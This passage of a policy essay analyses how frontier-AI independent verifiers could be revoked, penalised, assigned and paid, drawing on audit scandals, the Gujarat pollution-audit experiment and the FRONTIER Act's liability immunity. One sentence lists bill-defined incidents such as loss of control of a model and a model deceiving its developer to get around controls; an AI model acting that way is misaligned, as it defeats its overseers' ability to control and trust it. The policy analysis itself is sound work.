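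In the EU, the national authority that designated an assessor must investigate "without delay" if it has reason to think the assessor no longer qualifies. It must hear the assessor's side, and its response must fit the seriousness of the failure. If the authority is reluctant to act against a local firm, the European Commission can itself investigate and, as a last resort, suspend or withdraw the designation. Neither American text gives a second body the power to revoke.

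### Judging assessors by outcomes

Supporters of IVOs often present the outcome ground as central to the system. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a license when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field." The appeal is that an assessor can't excuse a bad result by pointing to its paperwork. TÜV Rheinland, which approved the French breast implants filled with industrial silicone, had no general duty under EU law to test them, so conduct rules might not have covered its failure. An outcome rule would have.

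For AI, though, bad outcomes may be too rare to show which assessors are lenient. Suppose a careful assessor's clients each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, while a lenient assessor's clients each have a 1% chance. If each assessor has two clients, then over five years the careful one has a 99% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90% chance. The lenient assessor allows ten times as much risk, but its record will probably look just as good.

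A catastrophe may follow a sound assessment. If nine in ten assessors were careful in this example, about half of all catastrophes would involve careful assessors' clients. An accreditor that automatically revoked accreditation after every catastrophe would therefore remove a careful assessor about half the time.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a catastrophe. It refers to models that "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable risk mitigation, and mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a near miss could be enough evidence. Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident don't require any harm: unauthorized access to model weights (including theft or alteration), loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls.

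These incidents are more common than catastrophes, which makes this ground for revocation more usable. However, an incident doesn't prove that a model's risks outweighed its benefits. To revoke, the Under Secretary would have to estimate both and persuade a court that the estimate wasn't arbitrary. An IVO with good lawyers would argue that a popular model's benefits are enormous, and the developer would presumably support that argument.

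The bill gives an IVO a defense if it can show that it had already reported the relevant flaw and recommended an adequate fix. The failure must also have happened because the developer didn't carry out the fix, not because of any deficiency in the IVO's work. This limited defense is sensible, since an assessor can't force a developer to follow its advice.

But the defense doesn't protect an IVO that used the best methods available and found nothing wrong. Suppose an IVO approves a model with a dangerous ability that no existing test could have revealed, and the ability surfaces a year later. The IVO couldn't have reported the flaw, so however skilled it is, it loses its license if the Under Secretary finds that the model's risk mitigation was unacceptable.

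The defense also gives IVOs a reason to report every deficiency they can think of. Drug makers face a similar incentive, because they may be sued over a side effect missing from the label. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) examined more than 5,600 American drug labels and found an average of about 70 side effects on each. A serious weakness in a developer's monitoring could likewise be hard to find in an IVO's report that also lists dozens of remote possibilities.

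This has some limits. An item supports the defense only if it has an adequate fix. The IVO must also give its opinion of the developer's response. If the developer ignored most of a long list and the IVO still approved its response, the IVO would find it hard to blame the developer later. To avoid this, the IVO would have to insist on every item, and the developer would probably look for a less demanding assessor.

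A better version would require the IVO to rank its findings by seriousness, as METR does when it separates significant issues from minor ones, and would apply the defense only to flaws the IVO had ranked as serious. It would also protect an IVO whose work met the professional standard of the time. Connecticut's law comes closer to this. Its outcome ground applies only if the harm or risk "reflects a material deficiency" in the IVO's methods, standards or processes, so an IVO isn't punished merely for bad luck.

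Once the state has to prove a deficiency, though, the outcome ground adds little to the grounds based on conduct and methods. Outcomes are probably more useful as triggers for review. Any serious incident involving an approved model could automatically prompt a review of the IVO's files by people who had no part in licensing the IVO. The accreditor would then decide based on what the IVO did and what it could reasonably have known.

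### The fall of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest audit firms, with about 85,000 employees and roughly 2,300 listed clients in the United States. In June 2001, before the Enron scandal, the SEC fined it $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. The fine equaled about seven weeks of what Enron alone had paid Andersen in 2000, and Andersen kept its right to audit.

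In October 2001 the SEC began asking questions about Enron's accounts. Andersen employees in Houston shredded large numbers of Enron documents until early November, when a subpoena arrived. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December, and Andersen disclosed the shredding in January 2002.

Federal prosecutors charged Andersen as a firm with obstruction of justice in an indictment made public on March 14, 2002. Large clients had already started to leave, and hundreds followed over the next few months. A jury convicted the firm on June 15. SEC rules bar convicted felons from practicing before the commission, so Andersen agreed to stop auditing listed companies by the end of August. Its partners and staff moved to other firms, and in October a judge sentenced what remained of Andersen to a $500,000 fine and probation.

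In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the trial judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict the firm without finding that it knew it was doing wrong. Prosecutors later dropped the case, but by then Andersen no longer operated as an audit firm.

The charge against Andersen concerned shredded documents, so no court or regulator ruled in this case on whether its Enron audits were bad enough for it to lose the right to practice. Most of the damage also came before any appeal could help, because a disgraced auditor makes its clients' accounts look suspicious too, and clients had little reason to wait for a verdict. A successful appeal can restore an assessor's license without bringing back the clients who left while the appeal was pending.

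Punishing Andersen made the other four big audit firms much harder to replace. Most of Andersen's large clients moved to them, and by 2008 they audited 98% of the 1,500 largest American public companies, according to the Government Accountability Office. A company often can't choose from all four, since one may be selling it consulting services and another may audit its main competitor.

### When there are too few assessors to lose one

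In 2005, KPMG admitted to selling tax shelters that had helped wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in taxes. Prosecutors had charged Andersen about three years earlier, but they agreed to defer KPMG's prosecution if the firm paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. Many observers believed they did so partly because they were concerned about reducing the four large audit firms to three.

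KPMG later received inside information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and used it to improve its files on those audits, which undermined the inspection system. In 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50 million and required it to review its ethics controls. Prosecutors charged several of the people involved, but KPMG continued to audit listed companies.

Germany's audit regulator was similarly cautious after the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company whose accounts included €1.9 billion that didn't exist. EY had approved those accounts for years. In 2023 the regulator fined EY €500,000. It also barred EY for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest businesses, but let it keep its existing clients.

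In 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm that audited mostly small companies, along with its owner. The SEC accused the firm of faking much of the required documentation for its audits, in work that had gone into more than 1,500 filings, and the firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million. BF Borgers' alleged misconduct was more blatant than EY's, so the two cases aren't a clean test of whether size protects a firm. But BF Borgers' hundreds of clients could find other small auditors, while Germany's largest companies had only a few firms to choose from.

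In a concentrated market, a regulator wants every assessor to believe that bad work will end in revocation. But after misconduct, revocation can't undo the bad reports and can leave innocent clients without an assessor, so the regulator is tempted to accept a fine and a promise to improve instead. Assessors know this, so r, the chance that detection leads to revocation, may be low even if the law makes revocation mandatory. The largest assessor is the least likely to lose its accreditation, because removing it would cause the most disruption.

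Under the FRONTIER Act, revoking a single license could leave developers without an IVO from the beginning. The duty to hire an IVO starts a year after the first one with spare capacity is licensed, so a single IVO with room for one client could set the deadline for all the largest developers. If no other IVO had a license by then, revoking its license would leave its clients unable to comply, and the bill has no grace period for a developer whose IVO loses its license. The maximum fine is $1 million for each day of violation, though the attorney general could decline to seek fines.

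The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on how many IVOs exist and how much work they can take. This would inform Congress of a shortage but would not relieve it. A simple amendment could delay the assessment requirement until, say, three unrelated IVOs were ready to accept clients. Assessments would probably start later as a result, and developers might benefit from slow licensing, so the amendment would need a deadline after which a government body would do the assessments itself.

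Connecticut can approve up to five IVOs for its pilot, which runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. Because the pilot is voluntary, a developer whose IVO loses approval breaks no law. The state can therefore revoke approval with less disruption than the federal government could, although an early revocation would reflect badly on a program meant to show that the idea works.

### Penalties short of revocation

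In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator whose only penalty is drastic will rarely use it, and that companies will notice. They recommended a range of measures, from persuasion and warnings through fines to suspension and revocation. The regulator uses the mild ones often and moves to harsher ones when those fail.

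Penalties smaller than revocation must still be large enough to deter leniency. In the earlier example, being strict cost an assessor an expected $4 million in lost business, and there was a 10% chance that anyone would discover leniency. To make strictness worthwhile, the penalties for a discovered case must average more than $40 million. If the accreditor revokes a $50 million license in half of these cases, the penalty in the other half must be over $30 million. Few regulators would fine a specialist AI assessor that much, and many assessors couldn't pay it.

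If inspections raise the chance of discovery to 50%, the average penalty needs to be only a little over $8 million, which a serious fine or a short suspension could achieve. Frequent inspection therefore lets an accreditor rely on penalties it would be willing to use. Andersen's $7 million fine over its Waste Management audits was unlikely to change its behavior, because the firm was so large and its chance of being caught at other clients was presumably low.

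The FRONTIER Act gives regulators few penalties for IVOs short of loss of license. Its fines apply only to developers, even though it forbids IVOs from knowingly misleading anyone in their reports. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which leaves room for warnings and improvement plans, but Congress would have to clearly authorize fines against IVOs. Fathom has asked for a fuller range of tools to push developers into fixing problems early, and regulators need the same for IVOs.

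### Partial suspension

A partial suspension stops an assessor from doing the work it did badly but lets it continue the rest. In 2015 the SEC barred Standard & Poor's from rating one common type of commercial mortgage security for a year, after finding that the firm had misled investors about how it rated those securities. Standard & Poor's could keep rating everything else, so the suspension did little harm to the wider market. An AI accreditor could similarly suspend an IVO's right to assess biological risks while letting it continue to assess cybersecurity, provided the IVO's license covered the two separately.

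A second option is to ban an IVO from taking new clients, as Germany did with EY. This protects existing clients from disruption while still depriving the IVO of future business. But there are so few frontier AI developers that an IVO with two or three of them as clients might not expect any new ones in the next two years, in which case the ban would cost it almost nothing.

Even a short suspension of existing work can put an audit firm out of business. In 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, one of the country's four largest audit firms, for two months after some of its accountants had helped the cosmetics company Kanebo falsify its accounts. The regulator chose July and August, when most Japanese companies had finished their annual audits. But many clients left, and PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose network ChuoAoyama belonged to, set up a new Japanese firm that took on some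 of the largest. ChuoAoyama changed its name, became involved in another scandal and closed in 2007.

Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) found that clients left ChuoAoyama as doubts about its work grew, before it was clear that the firm would close. Lawsuits against auditors are rare in Japan, so they attributed the departures to concern about the quality of the firm's audits. This helps deterrence, because clients punished bad auditing on their own. But it also makes it harder for a regulator to keep a penalty mild, since it can't control how clients will react.

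### Clients, old reports and spare capacity

A regulator will find it easier to revoke a license if it has planned for the auditor's clients. When Andersen was failing, the SEC let its clients file unaudited accounts on time and add audited ones within 60 days. When the SEC barred BF Borgers, it told the firm's clients to hire a new auditor before their next filings. They didn't have to amend old filings just because of the ban, but they had to consider whether those filings had problems.

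The EU's AI Act has the most complete rules. An assessor that loses its designation must tell its clients within ten days. The designating authority must secure the assessor's files and report within three months on how the loss affects the certificates the assessor has issued. The assessor must suspend or withdraw any that it shouldn't have issued. The others can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the AI systems pose no risk and another assessor agrees in writing to take responsibility for them.

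Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody would take over an IVO's duty to warn the government when an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, if that IVO's accreditation were revoked. The Under Secretary could order the developer to get a new assessment if another IVO were available. A firm that is closing down may also neglect its files, so the accreditor should copy them when it opens an investigation, before anyone has a reason to destroy them.

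An IVO's old reports shouldn't all become worthless automatically when it loses its license. Its earlier work might still be sound if it lost the license because a developer had bought it, but every report would be suspect if it had invented test results. The accreditor could repeat a sample of the tests, starting with the most widely used models, and publish a list of the reports that people can still rely on. In the meantime, developers the IVO had assessed might keep existing models in service but release no new ones without a temporary assessor.

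The market also needs enough spare capacity for the remaining assessors to take on the clients of one that closes. If there are n assessors of equal size, this requires each to normally use no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity, which is 80% with five assessors and 50% with two. Conflict-of-interest rules increase the spare capacity needed, because a developer may not be able to use every assessor that has room. Idle experts are expensive, so no assessor would keep this much capacity in reserve unless somebody paid for it.

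The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that already evaluates advanced models, could provide part of the reserve by taking over urgent assessments for a few months. King reports that an earlier draft of the bill gave the center a role in the IVO system and authorized $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029. The FRONTIER Act dropped that role. King thinks the center could supply shared testing methods without becoming a regulator. Those methods would also make it easier for a new assessor to continue the old one's work.

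### Banning individuals

The accreditor can also punish the people responsible and let the firm keep working. The SEC did this in the Waste Management case when it barred several Andersen partners for up to five years. A personal ban removes little auditing capacity and affects the person who was most tempted to be lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, the lead partner would sign every assessment report, so the accreditor would know whom to investigate first. But the bill doesn't give the Under Secretary the power to ban that person.

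Bans on individuals also have drawbacks. The partner who signed may have acted under pressure from managers who signed nothing, and a firm can blame one employee to protect the rest. Andersen fired the partner in charge of its Enron account soon after disclosing the shredding, although he and other senior partners had reviewed the account's risks together in February 2001 and decided to keep the client. It should therefore be possible to ban anyone who ordered or approved the misconduct. In a field with only a few hundred specialists, bans should usually be temporary and might allow the person to do technical work under supervision.

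Without personal bans, revoking a firm's license can achieve little. The same people could form a new company, describe the same methods in a new plan and apply again. The FRONTIER Act would require them to show that they were qualified and independent of the AI industry, but not to disclose that they had led an IVO that lost its license.

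## Changing who selects and pays the assessor

Conflict-of-interest rules, inspection and revocation are meant to stop the assessor from trying to please the developer, but the developer is still the assessor's customer. Taking away some of the developer's powers as a customer would be a more direct remedy.

### Four separate decisions

In an ordinary audit contract, the developer provides the money, negotiates the fee, picks the assessor and can dismiss it. A law or a contract can give each of these powers to a different party, although people often lump them together as "who pays".

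Changing only part of how an assessor is selected and paid may achieve little. New York sets the price of a car emissions test, but drivers still choose the garage, and garages still cheat to keep their customers. Donors pay for METR's evaluations, but METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. By contrast, listed companies must pay the levy that mostly funds the PCAOB, but they can't choose its inspectors or stop paying because they dislike a finding. A developer could fund an AI audit in the same way without controlling it.

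The powers to pick and dismiss the assessor matter most because they determine s, the extra chance of losing a client by being strict, in the strictness condition. In the original example, s was 40 percentage points, and the accreditor had to revoke the license in at least 80% of the cases of leniency it discovered. Suppose the developer loses both powers, and s falls to 5 points rather than zero because the developer can still complain to whoever now makes the decision. The expected loss from strictness drops from $4 million to $500,000, and the accreditor can deter leniency by revoking the license in just over 10% of discovered cases.

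Without any new law, a developer could give up its power to dismiss its assessor, for example by signing a three-year contract that it can neither cancel nor renew. The assessor would then have no more business to win or lose from that developer. But the developer could still pick an agreeable assessor at the start, and the assessor would still want work from other developers.

### The experiment in Gujarat

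The best evidence for changing who selects and pays the assessor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1995, farmers there sued the state government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who would visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send an annual report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

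The court's scheme had many of the usual safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm that filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

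The researchers and the board tried a different system on plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. Of the 473 plants in the study, 233 were in the new system and 240 stayed in the old one, with chance deciding which. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. This covered the work and a modest profit.
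- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boilers), but the repeat readings showed that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this to roughly 5%.

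Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued in the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of extreme readings lowers the estimate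 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because of how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. AI developers might also ignore honest reports if nobody acted on them.

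### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four parts separately, so they couldn't estimate what random assignment would achieve alone. Reported pollution was already higher under the new system in the first season, before accuracy pay began, so some combination of the other three parts must have had an effect.

The evidence for accuracy pay is better, though not experimental. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, while reports in the old system barely changed. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat readings helped. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately at plants in the old system, though not at plants in the new one. They may have realized that checks could happen in the old system too.

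Higher pay alone probably didn't make auditors honest, since firms working in both systems had the extra income whichever plant they visited. But it may have given them more to lose if the board decertified them (a higher L in the strictness condition).

The parts also depend on one another. Even with a fixed fee, a plant that chooses its own auditor can shop for a lenient one. If the fee doesn't cover the work, an assigned auditor may still invent readings. And if nobody checks the readings, the plant can bribe the auditor. The researchers tentatively put the full package's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but both estimates were incomplete or uncertain.

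Many auditors in Gujarat seem to have made up numbers, which is easier to detect than a generous judgment. AI assessors are more likely to interpret ambiguous evidence leniently, and may not notice they are doing so. Assigning assessors should reduce this bias by giving them less reason to favor the developer, but the Gujarat experiment didn't test that.

### What Gujarat did next

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012. The High Court, which had created the original scheme, also had to approve the changes and did so only in 2015. Software then assigned the auditors, so neither plants nor officials could choose them. According to J-PAL, plants also began to pay the fixed fee themselves. Gujarat thus separated funding from control, as an AI levy would.

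The repeat checks took much longer to introduce. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the 2015 guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that in 2019 officials were still reading the auditors' reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie, which had helped fund the experiment, that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suspected that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, had delayed the rest.

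Random assignment continued, and Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reports that the board planned to use it for that year's audits. But India's national auditor, the CAG, found problems when it reviewed audit reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019 for *Other important issues*. Only six gave the total amount of air pollution a plant emitted, and five of those totals were wrong. Some measurements didn't match the board's inspection data, and the public couldn't see the reports. The board was also understaffed, with 105 of its 513 posts vacant.

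These findings show that an auditor the plant didn't choose can still do poor work. They don't show whether false reports fell after 2015, because missing calculations may reflect poor instructions or weak skills. The state had kept the lottery and the fee that plants paid, which were cheap, but postponed the part of the package that needed inspectors.

Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar systems but didn't adopt them. Neither state had private auditors to build on, and their boards feared legal challenges. India's national rules of August 2025 include random assignment and bar auditors with ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules still need repeat audits where the risk is greatest and pooled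 fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

### The plan to assign credit-rating agencies

After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States came close to taking away bond issuers' power to choose their rating agencies. Senator Al Franken proposed that a board under the SEC assign an agency to give each new structured product its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought more afterward, but investors would have had one rating from an agency the issuer hadn't picked.

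Congress weakened the plan in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 939F required the SEC to study the assignment system first, then introduce it unless the agency decided that an alternative "would better serve the public interest and protection of investors", as quoted in Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

Opponents argued that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved, and that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to improve. In December 2012 the SEC's staff described three options, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick. The SEC could assign agencies, find other ways to pay them, or change an existing program that gives rival agencies access to the data behind a rating so they can publish their own. The staff didn't choose among these but recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in 2013. The SEC tightened other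 rules for rating agencies in 2014 but never introduced assignment.

The objection about incentives is reasonable if the lottery treats every agency alike. A board could give more work to agencies with better records, but it might have to wait years for enough defaults to identify them. An AI regulator would have even fewer outcomes to judge assessors by, so it would have to rely on repeat tests and inspections of assessors' files.

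The plan also failed because the law let the SEC put off a decision. Congress could avoid this with AI by setting a date on which assignment starts automatically. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for progress toward other payment models by the end of 2026, though they didn't recommend one because there was so little evidence. The six companies that signed the White House accord are now due to hire their own auditors by the same date.

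### Alternatives for AI

The main alternatives shift different combinations of the four powers. The table shows a typical version of each, although the details could vary.

| | Provides the money | Sets the fee | Picks the assessor | Can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Developer | Developer and assessor | Developer | Developer |
| Levy with assignment | All developers | Regulator | Regulator or a lottery | Regulator |
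| Rotation from an approved list | Developer | Developer and assessor | A fixed order | Regulator, until the term ends |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | No fee; legislature sets the budget | Law | Government |
| Philanthropy | Donors | No fee; donors fund a budget | Developer, by granting access | Developer, by ending access |
| Payment by customers | Customers | Customers and assessor | Customers | Customers |

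**A levy with assignment by the regulator** would copy the Gujarat system most closely. Assessors would try to please the regulator instead of the developer. Stein and colleagues expect assessors appointed by a public body to compete on quality, because good work would earn them another appointment. This depends on the regulator wanting strict audits. An official who wanted to protect the industry could keep assigning lenient assessors, which is a good reason to assign them by lottery. A levy would cost more than ordinary contracts if it also paid for repeat tests, but it could fund training and keep specialists available between assessments.

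Rotation from an approved list is cheaper to run. The order needs to be fixed or random, because a developer that chooses the next name on the list can still pick a lenient assessor. An assessor near the end of its term has little to gain from the developer, but it may still want consulting work afterward. Each change also means paying a new team to learn the developer's systems, though it would give more assessors experience with frontier models. Under Gujarat's original three-year limit, plants chose the next auditor and false reports remained common, which suggests that rotation alone is not enough.

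Government institutes don't need to win clients, but they answer to governments that may want their country's AI companies to succeed or may be major customers of those companies. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of about £66 million, according to Brundage and colleagues. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of auditors, and up to a dozen to investigate a single threat thoroughly. Government pay makes them hard to recruit. But an institute can use classified knowledge about weapons and give its staff security clearances, so it is well suited to the most sensitive tests.

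Philanthropy costs developers and taxpayers nothing, and it has already paid for some of the field's best expertise. Its main weakness is that the developer still decides which assessors to give access. Donors can also have a stake in a developer or strong opinions about AI risk, so an assessor may worry that either a reassuring report or a harsh one will disappoint them. Their priorities can change too, so donations are an unreliable way to fund audits that the law requires every six months.

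Large customers who paid for audits would have good reason to want accurate reports about the products they buy. Auditors found more violations in factories when the brands paid than when the factories did. But a bank that uses a model for customer service may care much more about reliability than about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Customers can also be biased, as investors were when they paid a rating agency that favored high-yield bonds. Each customer would prefer to let others pay for the audit, and few could judge the assessor's skill. A group of large buyers could share the cost and hire experts to choose the assessor, but it would need the developer's cooperation to see anything confidential.

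### A levy in numbers

A made-up example shows what a levy might cost. Suppose six developers each need two deep assessments a year at $5 million each, for a total of $60 million. Assessors use only 80% of their capacity so that the others can take over if one loses its license. They therefore need $75 million of capacity, and the idle part adds $15 million to the cost. A second team repeats parts of three assessments for $2 million each, and the regulator spends $9 million on inspectors and administration. This brings the total to $90 million a year.

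If the six developers spend a total of $300 billion a year on AI development, a 0.03% levy on that spending would cover the full cost. A developer that spends $100 billion would pay $30 million, and one that spends $5 billion would pay $1.5 million. Under an equal split, each would pay $15 million, which is trivial for the larger company but ten times what the smaller one would pay under the levy.

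A levy on spending therefore makes the largest developers subsidize the others' audits. They might object, although their models may well carry more risk. They could also try to lower their bills by labeling AI spending as something else, so the levy should use figures their financial auditors already check. Whatever the formula, no developer's bill should depend on which assessor it gets or what the assessor finds.

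Developers would still have some influence through the levy if they could lobby to cut it after a harsh report. To prevent this, Congress could fix the rate for several years and send the money straight to a separate fund. It would also need to provide startup money for the first inspectors, since a new levy takes time to collect. Otherwise, the regulator might begin as Gujarat did, with assignment but no repeat checks.

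### Random assignment with only a few assessors

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Frontier AI has far fewer potential assessors. Suppose a regulator licenses five, but only two can test properly for biological weapons risk. A lottery among all five would choose a competent one just 40% of the time, so it should include only assessors accredited for the test in question. If one of those two has a conflict of interest, only one is left and the selection can't be random.

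Even then, assignment would help, mainly because the developer couldn't choose or dismiss the assessor. That doesn't require randomness, since the lottery is mostly meant to stop officials from playing favorites. With one candidate, the regulator would need to publish its reasons for excluding the others and set the fee, because the assessor could otherwise charge whatever it wanted.

Developers will sometimes have good reasons to object to an assigned assessor, such as poor security or close ties to a rival. But a developer that can strike one name from a list of three can always remove the strictest assessor. Developers should have to give the regulator a specific reason for each objection, and the regulator should decide quickly.

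Frequent reassignment would waste scarce expertise. A team that needs three months to learn a developer's systems would spend half of a six-month assignment learning, but only an eighth of a two-year one. Duflo and colleagues similarly think that assignments longer than a year may work better for financial audits. A two-year term with no immediate renewal would preserve most of the benefit of assignment and give the next team time to take over.

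Every new assessor also learns secrets that someone could steal. Brundage and colleagues recommend two ways to reduce the risk: having assessors work on the developer's premises and having them use devices the developer monitors. They also describe secure computing environments that hide the assessor's tests from the developer and the model's details from the assessor. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Until such tools work at full scale, a developer's security team will probably be able to see much of what an assigned assessor does.

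Assigning an assessor does little good if the developer can limit what the assessor sees. The law would need to set a minimum level of access, including internal documents and versions of the model without safeguards. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the assessor could treat the missing evidence as a sign of a problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend this and point to similar practice in financial auditing. It would discourage developers from withholding evidence without requiring the assessor to guess what the missing documents contained.

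Accuracy pay is the hardest part of the Gujarat package to copy. A second team can measure the same smokestack and compare the numbers, but no equivalent measurement shows whether a safety framework is adequate. If assessors earned bonuses for agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to use the same methods and avoid unusual findings. It would be safer to pay bonuses only for results that someone can verify, such as benchmark scores or the discovery of planted flaws.

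Stein and colleagues would leave governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight and involve public bodies directly in the most sensitive model tests. There are probably already enough accounting and cybersecurity firms to assign compliance audits by lottery, so that change could start before changes to the deepest tests. For those tests, a government institute could work alongside an assigned specialist and repeat a sample of the specialist's results.

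A transition period might be necessary while the pool of specialists grows. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Josephine Schwab suggests one for New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that doesn't require independent assessment. Developers would choose their own assessors for about 18 months while the state set up accreditation. A fixed end date would stop this arrangement from becoming permanent, but the state would have to train or recruit enough assessors by then.

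## Liability and insurance

An assessor that a regulator assigns and a levy pays for may still lose nothing if it approves a dangerous model, because the harm falls on other people. Liability would make the assessor pay for some of it. This adds a term to the strictness condition:

s × V < (d × r × L) + (h × w × D)

Here h is how much leniency raises the chance of a harm that leads to a lawsuit, w is the chance that the victims win, and D is what the assessor would have to pay.

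In the original example, strictness cost the assessor $4 million in expected business. Leniency cost only $2.5 million if the accreditor revoked the license in half of the cases it discovered, so liability has to add $1.5 million to the cost of leniency to make the two equal. Suppose leniency raises the chance of a $30 million claim by 10 percentage points and the victims win half the time. The added expected cost is then 0.1 × 0.5 × $30 million, or exactly the $1.5 million needed.

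Suppose leniency instead adds one percentage point to the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe. The nominal expected liability is $50 million, but an assessor can't pay more than its assets. If it has $50 million, its expected cost is $250,000. Lawyers call a defendant in this position "judgment-proof". Liability therefore gives assessors a strong reason to prevent fairly common, moderate harms but a weak one to prevent catastrophes, unless they are rich or well insured.

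### Immunity for licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this liability for IVOs. Under section 5(q) of the U.S. House bill, an IVO that held a license when it assessed a model would be immune from suits over any catastrophe the model later caused. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury resulting from the IVO's "willful misconduct".

The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under this definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". They also couldn't demand the IVO's documents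 until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal of the case and the court had ruled on any such request.

Careless work alone wouldn't meet this definition, and neither would sincerely reading the evidence in a client's favor. Some fraud would also go unpunished in court. If an IVO invented its test results and the model then carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $10 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners couldn't recover anything from the IVO, because the exception doesn't cover property.

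The immunity also has an odd threshold. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An IVO might therefore face an ordinary negligence suit if a model injured 20 people but not if it injured 200. Compliance auditors, who don't need a license, get no immunity.

The main argument for immunity is that nobody could insure an IVO against the losses it might be liable for. It might earn $10 million from a developer whose model could do $100 billion of damage, and a jury that had seen the damage might blame the IVO even if its assessment was sound. Unlimited liability might also drive away large accounting firms, which have a great deal to lose, and leave the work to thinly funded startups with little money to compensate victims.

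Supporters of the bill also want new firms to enter the field. According to an argument published in Fortune (2026), the bill matters partly because it would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers to it. Few engineers would start a firm that a single lawsuit could destroy. The Government Accountability Office's yearly reports on the market would cover barriers to entry, but because immunity would apply from the start, they couldn't show how many firms would have entered without it.

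Immunity makes losing the license the main penalty for bad work, and regulators are reluctant to revoke licenses when there are few assessors. Researchers attributed financial auditors' willingness to warn about struggling clients partly to their fear of lawsuits. Immunity would remove that fear for the assessments where mistakes matter most. It would also remove a source of information, since lawsuits can force an assessor to hand over files that an underfunded accreditor never asked for.

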